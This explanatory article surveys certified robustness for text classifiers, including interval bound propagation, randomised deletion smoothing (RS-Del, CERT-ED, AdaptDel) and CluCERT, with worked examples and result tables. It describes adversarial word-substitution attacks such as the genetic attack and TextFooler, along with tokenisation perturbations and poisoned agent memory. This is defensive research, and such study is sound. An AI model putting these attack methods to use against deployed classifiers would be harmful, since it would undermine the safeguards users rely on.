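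## Can a model be proved safe against every text within the limits?

When an attack fails, either the model is safe or the search missed a text that would have caused an error. A proof of safety, called a certificate, covers every permitted text, including those never tested.

A computer can check every permitted text only when the set is small. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "you 've seen them a million times .", which has 2,951 versions with up to three typos, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), an attacker can replace any word in an IMDB review with a similar one, which gives the median review 10³¹ versions, too many to check.

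### Which limits a proof can use

A proof needs an exact description of the permitted texts. A cap on changed words provides one, and so does a fixed list of replacements for each word.

Some word lists change during an attack, though. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues looks up neighbours for the latest version of the text, so one swap can change which other swaps it allows. Jia and colleagues kept that attack's eight counter-fitted neighbours per word and its language-model filter, but they based both on the original text. They also banned repeated swaps at the same position.

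A minimum score under a sentence encoder gives no such description of the allowed texts. In general, the only way to find out whether a text passes is to run the encoder on it, so a proof would have to cover the behaviour of two neural networks, the encoder and the model being attacked. If the attack also uses fixed word lists, the encoder limit only removes texts from the set those lists allow, so a proof for the full set still holds for the texts that remain.

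A model could also treat all neighbouring words as the same word, so that no swap would affect it. Jia and colleagues found that this would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", into a single group, because chains of similar words connect them.

### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of outputs a network could produce for any permitted text. It starts by drawing a box around the vectors of each word's allowed replacements. The box runs from the smallest to the largest value of each vector entry among those replacements.

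Suppose a model classifies the review "great film", using these made-up vectors:

| Original word | Allowed words | Range of first entry | Range of second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | great (4, 1), good (3, 2), superb (5, 3) | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| film | film (1, 1), movie (1, 2) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

The model adds the two word vectors to get (a, b), computes the score 2a − b, and labels the review positive if the score is above 0. Adding the ranges puts a between 4 and 6 and b between 2 and 5. The score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. This is above 0, so the model labels all six versions of the review positive, and there is no need to check them one by one.

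The true lowest score is 4, for "good movie". The bound is lower because it combines the first entry of "good" with the second entry of "superb", and no allowed word has that vector. If a positive label required a score above 3.5, the model would still label all six versions positive, but this method couldn't prove it.

In a larger network, the ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next, and their excess width tends to build up. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too wide to be useful for BERT.

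### Training a model so that the proof works

Even for shallow networks, the ranges are usually too wide after ordinary training. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to reduce both the ordinary error and the worst error the ranges allow. They began with small boxes and gradually enlarged them. They also let the model adjust the word vectors before drawing the boxes, so that each set of allowed words fitted its box more tightly. Without that adjustment, they couldn't get certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development data.

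The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on IMDB. The model's true accuracy over all permitted texts is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy against an attack, since a better search might find more errors.

| Training | Accuracy against the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly swapped words added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
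| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the model trained on random swaps, the true figure could be between 0.3% and 35.2%. For the one trained with interval bounds, the two limits are almost equal, so a stronger attack could do little better. The certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds to compute, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

The cost was lower accuracy on unedited reviews, which fell from 89% to 81%.

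### Adding a cap on the number of swaps

Jia and colleagues allowed every word to change at once. With a cap of three swaps, for example, using a separate box for each word would include far too many texts, because each word could change regardless of how many others had changed.

Huang and colleagues found a tighter shape. Let x be the list of word vectors in the original text, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the changes made by three separate swaps. Making all three gives x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃, which is the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃. So if the method triples the change from every possible single swap, the shape with those points and x as its corners contains every text with up to three swaps.

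This takes far fewer calculations than checking each text. In the earlier example of a 20-word review with 50 replacements per word, a cap of two swaps allows 476,000 edited texts, but the shape has 1,001 corners. The method runs each corner through the first layer of the network and uses ordinary ranges for the later layers.

### Voting on texts with deleted words

Interval bounds require access to the network's internal calculations. Randomised smoothing only needs the model's answers, so it works with networks of any size. The version that uses random deletion has three steps:

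1. Make many copies of the text, deleting each word in each copy with probability p.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

If an attacker replaces r words, all r replacements are deleted from a copy with probability pʳ. What remains is the same as if the original words had been deleted, so the attack can affect only the other copies. No label's share of the vote can therefore change by more than 1 − pʳ.

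With p = 0.9 and r = 2, a label's share of the vote can fall by at most 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A label with more than 0.69 of the vote on the original text therefore keeps more than 0.50 after any two replacements and still wins.

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem that gives the same result. If the winning label has a share μ of the vote on the original, its share after r edits is at least μ − 1 + pʳ. Here the minimum is 0.69 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.50. The theorem also covers insertions and deletions, in any combination of up to r edits. Replacements are the worst case. For two insertions alone, a share above 0.5/0.81, or about 0.62, is enough.

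A higher deletion rate makes it possible to certify more edits, but there is a maximum even when every copy gets the same label:

| Deletion rate | Share needed for one edit | Share needed for two edits | Most edits that a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.86 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 6 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 13 |

A long text has too many possible deletion patterns to try them all, so in practice the share is estimated from a random sample. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate its share, with a confidence level of 95%. A certificate from smoothing therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike one from interval bounds. It also applies only to the voting system, not to the same model reading the full text once.

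*CERT-ED* applied the method to RoBERTa after training it on texts with deleted words. The median certified distance was two words on AG News and IMDB, six on spam emails and on LUN, a set of reliable and unreliable news articles, and eight on another news dataset. At the 90% deletion rate used for the emails and LUN articles, six was the largest distance that could be certified, so the vote on a typical text must have been nearly unanimous.

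Film reviews are harder than spam because a copy of a 231-word review keeps only about 23 words on average, and those may not include the reviewer's verdict. Accuracy on unedited IMDB reviews fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, while accuracy on spam hardly changed.

The results for interval bounds and deletion aren't directly comparable. Jia and colleagues certified reviews in which every word could change, but only to a few similar words. A deletion certificate covers only a few edits, but these can use any words, so two edits to a typical IMDB review can produce more than 10¹⁴ different texts.

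### AdaptDel changes the deletion rate with length

A fixed rate is a compromise, since a long article can lose 95% of its words and still be recognisable, but a short review can't. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, set the rate for a text of n words to

the larger of p₀ and 1 − k/n,

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k is the number of words that this minimum would leave, on average, in a text of average length. For IMDB, a minimum of 90% gives k = 23. A 460-word review then has a deletion rate of 95%, which raises the maximum certified distance from 6 edits to 13. Reviews of average length or shorter stay at 90%.

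Inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate, which complicates the proof. The method calculates a separate bound for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements, and certifies a distance only if all of them pass.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table compares both versions with a fixed rate of 90%. The distances are averages, measured in words, and misclassified texts count as zero.

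| Dataset | Average length | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate: accuracy, distance | AdaptDel: accuracy, distance | AdaptDel+: accuracy, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five star ratings | 134 words | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
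| LUN news | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The paper reports an average improvement of over 50% in certified distance, but the gains vary widely. AdaptDel's distances are 14% to 32% longer than those for the fixed rate. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the distance on emails and news, but adds only 3% on Yelp and 18% on IMDB.

Much of AdaptDel+'s lead probably comes from deleting more words. Raising plain AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95% increased its average distance on emails from 6.25 to 11.58, with accuracy still at 97.7%. On IMDB, the same change raised the distance to 4.26 but lowered accuracy to 85.3%.

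The paper also tested AdaptDel against attacks that can exceed the certified distance. On 200 IMDB reviews, TextFooler lowered its accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5%. That doesn't contradict the certificates, because TextFooler has no cap on changed words. On emails, accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.0%.

### Certificates for larger models

Smoothing can also be applied to large language models, although each certificate takes thousands of model runs. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by first asking a language model to pick out the most important words. It then makes copies of the text with some of those words randomly replaced by similar ones, discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote among the rest.

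The certified distance counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where changing one word could alter which other words the language model keeps. A certificate for two changes to the shortened text therefore may not cover every pair of edits to the full text. Replacing a word with a synonym also hides less than deleting it, because the synonym may still have some of the effect of the attacker's word.

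*SMSR* (2026) adapts the same kind of argument from words to the notes that AI agents store from earlier sessions. The limit is then on how many of the retrieved notes an attacker wrote.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the texts in its set. A certificate for word swaps doesn't cover the insertions that BAE and CLARE make. An edit-distance certificate does cover insertions, but it doesn't cover adding an invisible character to every word, because that counts as changing every word.

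Some changes to a model's input don't alter the text at all. A tokenizer normally splits a given word in one fixed way, but its vocabulary usually allows others, such as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" for "revolution". Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that random alternative splits reduced the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8% on questions about the letters in words. The edit distance is zero, so a limit on text edits can't describe this change. An attacker would need to control the tokens directly to exploit it.

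A certificate can also cover texts whose correct answer has changed. *RS-Del* gives the example "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier is certified against one edit to this short sentence, it must give all three sentences the same label, so at least one label is wrong.

The problem is smaller for long texts, since a few edits rarely turn a spam email into a legitimate one. But *CERT-ED* notes that a text's sentiment can depend on a single adjective, and *AdaptDel* calls edit distance only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

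Fixed lists of similar words are meant to avoid this problem, and they exclude "hates" as a replacement for "likes" if counter-fitting has separated the two. But the lists still contain errors from the word vectors, including synonyms for the wrong sense. Small shifts in meaning can also add up when every word can change at once. The genetic attack changed 15 words in one review, turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky", among other changes. A certificate for that review would require the model to give both versions the same label, even if readers would label them differently.
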